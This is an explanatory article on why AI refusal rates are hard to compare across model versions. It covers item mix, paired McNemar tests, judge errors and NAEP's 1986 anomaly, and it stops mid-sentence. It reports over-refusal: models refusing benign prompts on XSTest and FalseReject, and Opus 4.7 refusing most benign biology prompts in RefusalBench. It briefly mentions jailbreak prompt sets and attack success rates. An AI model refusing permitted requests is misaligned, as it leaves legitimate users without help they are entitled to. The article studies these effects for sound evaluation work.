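# Comparing AI model behaviour across versions when the test prompts have changed

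## What a refusal rate measures, and why new prompts change it

The refusal rate of an AI model is the share of its responses to a set of test prompts that count as refusals. Developers publish refusal rates when they release a language model, usually in a document called a system card, and outside researchers publish their own. Developers train models to decline some requests, such as those for working instructions for a weapon, and to answer others that only sound alarming. A refusal rate is the simplest check on whether that training worked. Evaluators often change the prompts between releases, and then a difference between the new rate and last year's may have little to do with the model, though readers naturally interpret it as a change in the model. Exam boards have long faced the same problem, because they write new questions every year and still have to keep scores comparable. Most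 of the methods for telling a changed model from a changed test come from educational testing.

An item is one test prompt and the rule for scoring the response to it. An item set is all the items in one evaluation, and the item mix is the share of those items in each category or level of difficulty. A version is one release or snapshot of a model, plus the settings under which the developer serves it. The judge scores the responses, and may be a person, a small classifier or another language model working from written instructions. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to respond in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests. Evaluators cannot observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from responses to particular items.

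### An average over particular prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Each item therefore has a probability of refusal, and that probability belongs to the pairing of an item with a version. Write p_i(v) for the probability that version v refuses item i. On an item set S with n items, the expected refusal rate is

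R(v, S) = (1/n) Σ p_i(v), summed over the items i in S.

No term in this formula depends on the version alone. If the items fall into categories, the same average becomes

R(v, S) = Σ w_c · r_c(v), summed over the categories c,

where w_c is the share of items in category c (the item mix) and r_c(v) is the version's refusal rate within that category. An evaluator who changes the shares changes the total, even if the model stays exactly as it was.

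A change in the mix of test prompts can lower a model's overall refusal rate even when the new version refuses more prompts of every kind. Suppose version 1 refuses 90% of plainly harmful prompts and 30% of borderline ones, while version 2 refuses 95% and 40%. The evaluator tests version 1 on a set that is four-fifths plainly harmful, then refreshes the set before version 2 comes out, adding many more borderline prompts.

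| | Refuses, plainly harmful | Refuses, borderline | Item mix (harmful/borderline) | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 30% | 80/20 | 78% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 40% | 40/60 | 62% |

The overall refusal rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% for version 1 and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 40% = 62% for version 2. It falls by 16 points even though version 2 refuses more often in both categories. Both rates are correct, but the difference between them doesn't measure how the model changed, because the mix of prompts changed too.

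If w is the share of plainly harmful prompts, version 1 refuses 30 + 60w percent of prompts and version 2 refuses 40 + 55w percent. On any shared mix, version 2's rate is 5 to 10 points higher. When the mixes differ, version 2's rate falls below version 1's 78% whenever plainly harmful prompts make up less than about 69% of version 2's set. An evaluator who knows the rates within each category can split the 16-point difference into a part due to the mix and a part due to the model, but the two headline rates alone aren't enough to tell which version refuses more on the same mix.

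### How far apart real test sets are

If anything, the invented numbers understate the effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied whether models give way more easily to a small request after refusing a large one. To find suitable prompts, Jordan first sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites to six commercial models. Each model received each prompt once, with no earlier conversation, and a response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other providers both labelled it as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused on five of the suites. The first three contain prompts that the suites' makers label benign, meaning that the prompts look unsafe but a model ought to answer them. The last two consist of harmful requests.

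| Suite | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (benign) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (benign) | 32.8 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 9.9 |
| FalseReject (benign) | 45.2 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 26.3 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 97.8 | 80.8 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 82.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 98.4 | 59.7 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 71.2 |

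A model's over-refusal rate means very little unless one knows which prompts were used. XSTest and FalseReject are both meant to measure the refusal of safe requests, yet Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 refuses 1.6% of the prompts on XSTest and 45.2% on FalseReject, with the same judges and procedure. Chance does not explain the gap, because FalseReject has 1,187 prompts and the sampling error on its figure is only about 1.5 percentage points.

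Google's Gemini 3 Flash refuses less than Haiku 4.5 on every suite in Jordan's screen, benign or harmful. But if an evaluator had reported Haiku 4.5 on XSTest one year and Gemini 3 Flash on FalseReject the next, over-refusal would seem to have risen from 1.6% to 15.2%. Changing the prompts reverses the comparison, as in the 78/62 example, this time with real models and prompts.

The low figures for Opus 5 on the harmful suites count only refusals that the model wrote. A separate classifier run by the provider stopped another 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts before Opus 5 could complete a reply, which brings the total to about 94%. The Haiku 4.5 column is a clearer illustration because the provider's input classifier blocked none of its prompts.

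An evaluator could replace every prompt in a set, keep the same number on weapons, drugs and fraud, and still end up with a much easier or much harder test. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as a script or a procedure, which a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. Each rewrite was tried four times, and 263 of the 265 never drew an agreed refusal. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have drawn none. Jordan did not run a control with paraphrases that still asked for the usable thing, so some of the effect might come from the rewording itself, but the effect is so large that what a prompt asks for almost certainly matters a great deal.

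### OpenAI's move from Standard to Production prompts

OpenAI's published safety figures contain a break of this kind. The company used to report the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, which checked that a model did not comply with requests that OpenAI's policies forbid. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that do not break the policy. It is similar to a refusal rate but not identical, because harmless answers also pass.

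In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, scored 1.000 in six of the test's eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. Testers call such a set saturated. When every recent model scores near the maximum, the set cannot show improvement and can show only large declines. OpenAI gave this as its reason for introducing a second set, the Production Benchmarks, whose conversations resemble those that real users have with its models and mostly run over many turns. It also said it would soon stop publishing the older set, and told readers to expect lower scores on the new one, which it designed to be more challenging.

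The July 2025 system card reports ChatGPT agent's scores on both the Standard and Production sets, and the Production scores are lower. On non-violent illicit requests, the model scores 1.000 on the Standard set and 0.826 on the Production set. On sexual content involving minors, it scores 1.000 and 0.854. Because the same model took both tests, the whole 17-point gap on non-violent illicit requests comes from the change of test.

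The card also shows a difference between models that the Standard prompts did not reveal. OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as level with its earlier model o3 on those prompts, but on the Production prompts for non-violent illicit requests, ChatGPT agent scores 0.826 and o3 scores 0.739. Comparing o3's near-perfect Standard result with ChatGPT agent's Production result would make this improvement look like a steep decline.

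By November, OpenAI had completed the change. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports the Production Benchmarks in place of the older set and explains that OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. A prompt gets into such a set because an older model handled it badly, but some of those bad responses happened by chance and would not recur on a second try. The older model therefore starts at a disadvantage even when both models get the same prompts, and a newer one can score higher without being any better on requests in general. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a clear example. Attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking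 and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected.

A benchmark can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, reports a score of 0.827 for GPT-5.5 Instant on the "hate" category of the Production Benchmarks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, the table of the same name lists 1.000 on "hate" for GPT-5.5 Instant and 0.982 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant did in May, but 1.8 points lower than it within the August table. The 1.8-point difference may well come from a single conversation, because the values in that row of the table (1.000, 0.982 and 0.965) are exactly what 57 conversations would yield with no failures, one failure and two.

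Scores in the other categories did not change in step with "hate". Between the two documents, GPT-5.5 Instant's score on gore fell from 0.703 to 0.604, while its score on non-violent illicit behaviour stayed at 0.957, so no single correction would bring the May figures into line with the August ones. Category labels can also mislead. In the May card, OpenAI merged its former "harassment" category into "hate", which therefore covered a different set of items than before, and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the items in it.

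In August OpenAI warned that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that scores from earlier system cards that do not reappear in the new table are generally not directly comparable with it. Google gives a similar warning in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, citing updated sets of queries and refined automatic scoring. The warnings are correct, but they offer no alternative to subtracting the old score from the new one for a reader who wants to know how a model has changed over two years.

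### What the comparison is meant to find out

Whether two refusal rates are comparable depends on the question they are meant to answer. A reader may want to know whether responses to these particular prompts changed, whether behaviour changed on some stated population of requests, or whether an underlying disposition changed. People easily confuse these questions, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

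Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw similar distinctions for attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to elicit bad behaviour succeed. They use the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The claim that the survival rate was higher on the new treatment is descriptive, because it only reports what happened in the trial. The claim that the treatment would help other patients is inferential, because it uses the trial's results to estimate survival rates in a wider population. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, because it also requires three-year survival to be the right basis for judging treatments, regardless of side effects or cost.

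Suppose next that the researchers had compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The comparison would be invalid, and a larger trial would not fix it, because more patients would only bring each estimate closer to its own target, and the targets differ. Chouldechova and colleagues call the missing condition conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. They also require measurement validity, meaning that the observed rates must measure those quantities accurately. Like the survival rates, refusal rates from two different item sets usually lack coherence because they estimate different quantities. Adding thousands of prompts to each set would make each estimate more precise without making the two comparable.

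The narrowest question an evaluator can ask is whether a model's responses to particular prompts changed between versions. To answer it, the evaluator gives both versions the same prompts, repeating each one enough times to distinguish a change from random variation in the responses. The prompts don't need to represent any wider set, but the answer applies only to those prompts.

To make a claim about a population, an evaluator also has to say which population, such as all requests that users sent in a given month or all English-language requests for help with fraud. The items then have to be a fair sample of that population, or the evaluator has to reweight them until they are. The Production Benchmarks are not a fair sample of ordinary use, and OpenAI states that their error rates do not represent average traffic. The difference between benchmark conversations and ordinary use can reverse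 a conclusion. OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Thinking slightly worse than its predecessor on the benchmark's conversations about emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In early measurements on live users, it found the same model better, with high statistical confidence. Both findings can be true, because the benchmark conversations are long and deliberately close to a worst case, while most real conversations are shorter and less extreme.

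Even when the test items resemble the population, an evaluator has to allow for the chance that a different sample would have given a different result. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the larger population they might have come from. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST's confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and it notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same should hold for refusals, so a difference that is real on 200 prompts can still be too uncertain to project onto another 200.

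Claims about a model's disposition are the hardest to support, and they are also what most readers take away from a headline such as "the new model is safer". Even in the worked example, where both category rates rise, the meaning of the rise is unclear. Version 2 refuses more of the plainly harmful prompts, which looks like an improvement, but it also refuses more borderline ones. If many of those were legitimate requests, the model has also become more likely to turn people away for no good reason. *Application*, a textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab on measuring the robustness of models, points out that a model which refuses every sensitive topic will do well on a test that counts only refusals, and recommends including benign items to catch this. The labels on the prompts can also be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using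 adult dating apps in a set of supposedly harmful prompts. A model that answers this request has shown no weakness in its safety training, even if the test counts the answer as a failure.

Some researchers treat strictness as a hidden quantity and estimate it statistically from a model's responses to many prompts. This method allows for some prompts being more likely to be refused than others, but it does not establish that the responses all reflect a single disposition.

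### Where an apparent change can come from

The notation that Chouldechova and colleagues use for attacks carries over to refusals and sorts the possible causes neatly. An evaluator sends prompt P_i to model L under conditions φ, receives the response L(P_i; φ), and passes it to judge J, which returns 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The observed rate is then

(1/n) Σ J(L(P_i; φ); P_i).

The model, the items, the judge and the conditions all enter this expression, and a change in any of them can change the result. Readers normally want to isolate the change in the model. The discussion so far has mostly been about the items because evaluators replace them so often and their effect is so large, but the judge matters too. Over Jordan's whole screen, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate is 32.8% when measured by a simple search for refusal phrases at the start of a reply, and 20.9% when measured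 by the pair of judge models.

Conditions are the rest of the set-up, such as the instructions placed before the conversation, the randomness setting, any earlier turns and any filters around the model. Even conditions that look trivial can affect the refusal rate. In the main experiment, Jordan had nine models answer one harmless factual question before a mildly contentious request, and compliance with that request was an average of 17.8 points lower than without the earlier question.

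GPT-5.5 Instant's rise from 0.827 to 1.000 on "hate" between May and August 2026 may reflect changes in both the model and the test. OpenAI lists policies, graders and datasets among the things that change. It also takes its comparison values from the latest versions of older models, so the model itself may have changed while keeping the same name. Someone with only the two published tables cannot tell how much of the 17-point rise came from each.

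## Running both versions on the same prompts

An evaluator who can still run both versions can give them the same prompts, with the same judge and settings, and compare the responses prompt by prompt. Differences in the mix or difficulty of the prompts then can't explain a difference between the two rates. This design gives the most direct evidence that behaviour changed between versions, and it needs far fewer prompts than a comparison of two separate sets.

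### Counting the prompts that changed

Suppose an evaluator sends 400 prompts to both versions, once each. The old version refuses 240 of them (60%) and the new one refuses 260 (65%).

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 230 | 10 |
| Old version answers | 30 | 130 |

Statisticians use the term "discordant pairs" for the 40 prompts on which the two versions differ. The other 360 cancel out in the difference between the rates, which is (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points.

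If the update had not changed the overall refusal rate, a discordant prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the exact McNemar test treats the 40 discordant prompts as 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. They count only splits towards lower accuracy, whereas the 0.2% here counts splits in both directions, because both increases and decreases in refusal matter.

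The size of the change needs a standard error. With b = 30 new refusals, c = 10 lost ones and n = 400 prompts, it is

SE = (1/n) √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = √39/400 ≈ 1.6 points.

If each version had received its own random sample of 400 prompts, the two sampling variances would simply add up:

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.65 × 0.35/400) ≈ 3.4 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point rise runs from about 2 to 8 points in the paired design, and from about −2 to 12 in the unpaired one. The rise is therefore good evidence of a real difference between the versions if the design is paired, but could easily be luck if it is unpaired. The evaluator would need about 1,900 prompts for each version to get the same precision from separate samples.

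Pairing helps because prompts usually differ much more than successive versions do. Nearly every model refuses certain requests and answers certain others, so with separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the requests that models refuse. The gain shrinks as the versions disagree on more prompts, because those disagreements determine the standard error. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and a tenth of items flip between correct and incorrect, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, much as in the example.

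They also recommend dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip, because these add cost without adding evidence of a change. This is sound advice for detecting a change, but anyone who wants to publish the refusal rates has to keep those prompts. If the evaluator dropped all 360 concordant prompts, the test result would stay the same, but the refusal rates would become 25% and 75%.

### Several responses to each prompt

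Some discordant pairs arise because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the randomness setting). On 32% of the prompts, the model switched between refusing, partly complying and complying at least once. Kübler and colleagues explain that responses can vary even at a temperature of zero, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

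Random flips of this kind go both ways, so they don't bias the McNemar test, but they can hide a real change. Sampling each prompt several times and comparing the shares of refusals makes this less likely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

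An analysis that counts five responses to one prompt as five independent prompts will make the result look too certain. Evaluators can avoid this by resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap. For a set of 400 prompts, the evaluator draws 400 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps all the responses from both versions for each prompt drawn and recomputes the difference in refusal rates. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. If the set contains paraphrases of the same request, the evaluator draws them together as one block.

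Resampling by prompt gives an interval for the wider population the prompts came from. For a claim about these 400 prompts alone, the interval can be narrower, because only the randomness of the responses matters. Wang points out that rerunning a fixed set of prompts measures only this randomness.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7) in May 2026 on the same 141 prompts about biological research. The prompts form 47 groups of three. Within a group the task stays the same, but the subject is benign, borderline or dual-use, meaning that the work could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Each version received each prompt five times, with the same system prompt and temperature, and three judge models classified each response by majority vote.

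| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Refuses, borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Refuses, dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses, all prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Judged by the majority of their five responses to each prompt, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agree on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refuses 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 answers, and answers none that Opus 4.6 refuses. Of those 23 prompts, 21 are benign and two are borderline.

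Weidener and colleagues apply the McNemar test to individual responses and count 112 new refusals and one reversal among 703 matched pairs. This treats the five responses to each prompt as independent, which they clearly aren't. The 112 new refusals are close to 23 × 5, which suggests that most of these prompts went from nearly always being answered to nearly always being refused. Counting by prompt, 23 against 0, is fairer and still leaves no doubt about the result, because 23 tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about once in four million attempts. The shared tasks don't undermine the result either, because each group has only one benign prompt, so the 21 benign changes come from 21 different groups.

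Youden's J is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. A model that separates the two perfectly scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Weidener and colleagues treat dual-use prompts as ones to refuse and benign prompts as ones to answer, so J falls from 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234 for Opus 4.7. They call the change a calibration regression, not a safety improvement.

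The evidence that legitimate users were worse off is strong, but the evidence that nothing was gained is weaker. The older versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement. A separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests has the same limitation, because all three versions refused each one on all five tries. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse every dual-use prompt, since these prompts keep a legitimate research context.

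The change may have come from outside the model. All the refusals by Anthropic's models on those 15 requests came from a content filter, and 99.8% of their refusals in the main test carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the refusals to the whole route by which a user reaches the model, including any filters. The distinction hardly matters to a biologist who wants an answer, but a researcher studying the effects of training would need to run the versions without the filter.

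### Fixed prompts with different raters

Keeping the prompts fixed helps less if other parts of the test change. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models that accept images as well as text, then tested their four successors in a second phase. It used 726 prompts that professional testers had written to elicit harmful responses, half of them text only and half with an image. Human raters scored how harmful each response was, and the attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew harmful content.

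| Earlier model | Attack success | Successor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | GPT-5 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.09 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.62 | Pixtral Large | 0.55 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.39 | Qwen Omni | 0.34 |

The newer GPT and Claude models also produced substantially fewer outright refusals than their predecessors, while Pixtral's refusals fell slightly and Qwen's rose. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives lower first-phase figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would make the two rises larger.

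However, the raters changed along with the models. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve the second, and Ford and colleagues did not run the old models again for the new panel. A stricter second panel could make an unchanged model look more harmful. Their statistical analysis allows for differences between raters, but this makes comparisons between phases less precise. The standard error for GPT-4o is about 0.06 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) when it is compared with other first-phase models, and about 0.24 when it is compared with second-phase models. Given how much the raters varied, switching from one small panel to another would account for most of that increase. The rises for GPT and Claude are still several times their standard errors, so they are probably real, but having the second panel rate some first-phase responses would have settled the question more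 easily than any statistical adjustment.

### Paired tests in a system card

OpenAI used a paired design in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, running four versions on the same Production Benchmarks. The table compares the newest two by the share of responses that do not break OpenAI's policies, and an asterisk marks a change that was significant on an exact paired McNemar test.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points |
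|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4* |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 |

The two older versions, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 0.844 and 0.766 on gore, so that score had both fallen and risen before. The four versions can be compared within this card because they all took the same tests. Comparisons with earlier cards are harder because OpenAI merged "harassment" into "hate" and tested updated snapshots of older models, whose scores may differ from those at launch. OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards, so the results reflect the model alone, whereas the Opus comparison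 reflects what a user of the service encounters.

Only gore and sexual content show statistically significant declines, although the score for hate fell by 7.7 points, more than the 5.1 points for sexual content. Significance depends on how many prompts were discordant, meaning that one version passed and the other failed, and on how those prompts split between the versions. The card gives neither figure. The extremism scores match what 53 conversations would yield if GPT-5.3 Instant failed none and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three. That split would give a p-value of 0.25, meaning that one this uneven would occur a quarter of the time by chance. With fewer than six discordant prompts, a two-sided exact test can't reach the 5% level even if they all changed in the same direction.

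Running eight tests at once carries the opposite risk, a false alarm. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one can be as high as about one in three. Weidener and colleagues guarded against this in their three comparisons of Opus versions by requiring a p-value below 0.0167, which is 0.05 divided by three. The 16-point drop on gore may well remain significant after such a correction, but readers can't check without the counts.

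### What "not significant" leaves open

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in the six categories without an asterisk, by which it means not significantly different. This doesn't show that the two perform equally well, because almost any two models will show no significant difference on a small enough test. If the extremism set really has 53 conversations, the result is compatible with a true decline of 10 points or more.

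To show that two versions behave alike, an evaluator has to set a margin beforehand, the smallest difference that would matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the new version's rate is lower than the old version's by less than the margin, and the other whether it is higher by less than the margin. At the usual 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in either direction.

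Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of items this takes. The work concerns models that engineers have compressed to save memory, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals. If d is the share of discordant items and m is the margin, an 80% chance of success requires about

n = 6.2 × d/m²

items, assuming that the true difference is zero. With 10% of prompts discordant, as in the worked example, an evaluator needs about 1,550 prompts for a margin of 2 points and about 390 for a margin of 4. If the true difference isn't zero, the requirement is higher. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

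Choosing a margin means judging how large a difference must be to have practical consequences. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether the software wrapped around a model changes its safety scores, and set the margin at 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. One set-up had a statistically significant effect that was within the margin, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter by that standard. The study reports results for each benchmark separately because a 2-point difference means something different when the starting rate is 98% than when it is 70%.

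If nobody set a margin beforehand, researchers can still use the data to work out which differences are too large to be plausible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this limit an exclusion bound and warns against presenting it as proof of equivalence. For example, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agreed on all 141 prompts. If these were a random sample of similar prompts, we could be 95% confident that the two versions differ on no more than about 2% of such prompts.

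Equal refusal rates can also hide many changes that cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models and found that the median share of items whose score changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose reporting the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, and treat it as a guide to which requests need inspection. In the worked example this share is 10%, twice the net change of 5 points. Part of it will be random variation, which an evaluator can estimate by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

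### Where the design stops

A paired comparison requires access to both versions, but developers retire old models. A new judge can still score a retired model's saved responses, but nobody can find out how that model would have handled a new prompt.

Prompts also become less useful for comparison as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports that Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and its predecessor, Opus 4, refused 0.05%. Both rates are close to zero, so the set is saturated, like OpenAI's Standard prompts. Harder prompts can make differences between versions easier to measure, provided that the evaluator doesn't pick them from one version's past failures.

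Published prompts may also end up in training data. A new version might then handle those prompts well without having changed on similar requests, and a paired test would detect a real difference that doesn't extend beyond the test set. RefusalBench fixed its 141 prompts before testing any model, which protects its comparison of the three Opus versions. Because the prompts are public, comparisons with models trained later don't have that protection. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. If a new version improves only on the old prompts, it has probably become familiar with them. Evaluators who publish results every year can also replace part of the set at each release.

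Even a perfect paired comparison depends on which prompts it includes. The overall refusal rate in RefusalBench rose by 16 points from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 because a third of the prompts were benign, and refusals of those rose by 43 points. With only the borderline and dual-use prompts, the two versions would have differed by little more than 2 points.

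## Keeping the judge and the test conditions the same

Equally able groups can score differently on two tests with the same questions. The best-known example comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US schoolchildren. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell so steeply between 1984 and 1986 that officials held back the results for months.

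Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left changes in how NAEP had run the test. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reports that an outside panel found pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had to answer more background questions. One of the panel's 15 members, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the fall in reading scores was real and suggested that a shift away from phonics had hurt weaker readers. Beaton and colleagues couldn't settle the question with the existing data, because they had no way to estimate the effect of the changes in procedure.

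In 1988 NAEP therefore ran an experiment, giving both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils so that a gap between the two sets of scores could not come from a change in the nation's reading. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). As Rothman reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that the large declines probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. They also found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery, and said that the results were still not fully understood. The scores of 13-year-olds had risen a little in 1986, so if their reading really slipped, the new conditions must have raised their scores while lowering those of the other two groups, and no single correction would have fixed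 all three.

NAEP left 1986 out of its list of trend results in reading. According to Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, NAEP also split the assessment into a main test, which can change with the curriculum, and a separate trend test, which keeps the same booklets and procedures. NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects* explains that changes in the surrounding questions or in time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when the change to be measured is small.

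Evaluators of language models have an easier task than NAEP did because they can run the same model under the old and new conditions on the same day. But they also have more conditions to track, starting with the judge.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly labels as something else. If p is the true refusal rate, then

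observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the refusals the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. The table applies the formula to two judges, with true refusal rates of 60% (for example, on mostly harmful prompts) and 1% (on benign prompts).

| True refusal rate | Judge A (sensitivity 95%, specificity 95%) | Judge B (sensitivity 85%, specificity 98%) |
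|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 52% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.8% |

Replacing judge A with judge B lowers the first rate by 7 points and halves the second, although the model hasn't changed. Judge A's 59% is nearly right partly by luck, because missed refusals lower the rate by 3 points and false alarms raise it by 2. On the benign prompts its errors don't offset each other, and about five in six of the refusals it reports are false alarms.

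If one judge scores both versions, the false-alarm rate cancels out and

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

A true rise of 10 points appears as 9 points with judge A and 8.3 with judge B. Both judges understate the change, but neither reverses its direction. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, as long as its biases stay the same across versions.

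That condition can fail even when the judge is unchanged. Suppose judge A catches 95% of blunt refusals but only 75% of gentle ones, and a new version words half its refusals gently. The judge's sensitivity on the new version is then 85%, and the observed refusal rate drops from 59% to 53% while the true rate stays at 60%. An evaluator who checked the judge only on the old version's responses would miss this drop in sensitivity.

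The judge's written instructions can matter as much as the model behind it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) asked ten models about moral dilemmas and varied whether a "yes" meant approving or opposing a course of action. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 would mean answering "no" whichever way the question was put. Labelling a refusal is easier than resolving a moral dilemma, so the effect on a judge is probably much smaller. Still, an evaluator who switches from "Did the model refuse?" to "Did the model comply?" should test the switch as they would any other change of judge.

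Huang let the models state their decisions in free text and had a separate judge record them. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, which is reassuring, though both could still make the same mistake.

### Rescoring old responses

An evaluator who has kept the old version's responses can run the new judge on them. Suppose the old version's published refusal rate was 59%, from judge A, and the new version's is 56%, from judge B, an apparent fall of 3 points. If judge B gives the old responses a rate of 52%, the change of judge lowered the rate by 7 points and the change of model raised it by 4. Since judge B understates differences, the true rise is about 5 points, from 60% to 65%.

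Replies from a retired model can still be rescored if they were saved. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later, and rescored saved replies with a second kind of judge.

If nobody kept the old responses, an evaluator can still correct each published rate, provided that someone checked each judge against human labels at the time. Rearranging the formula gives

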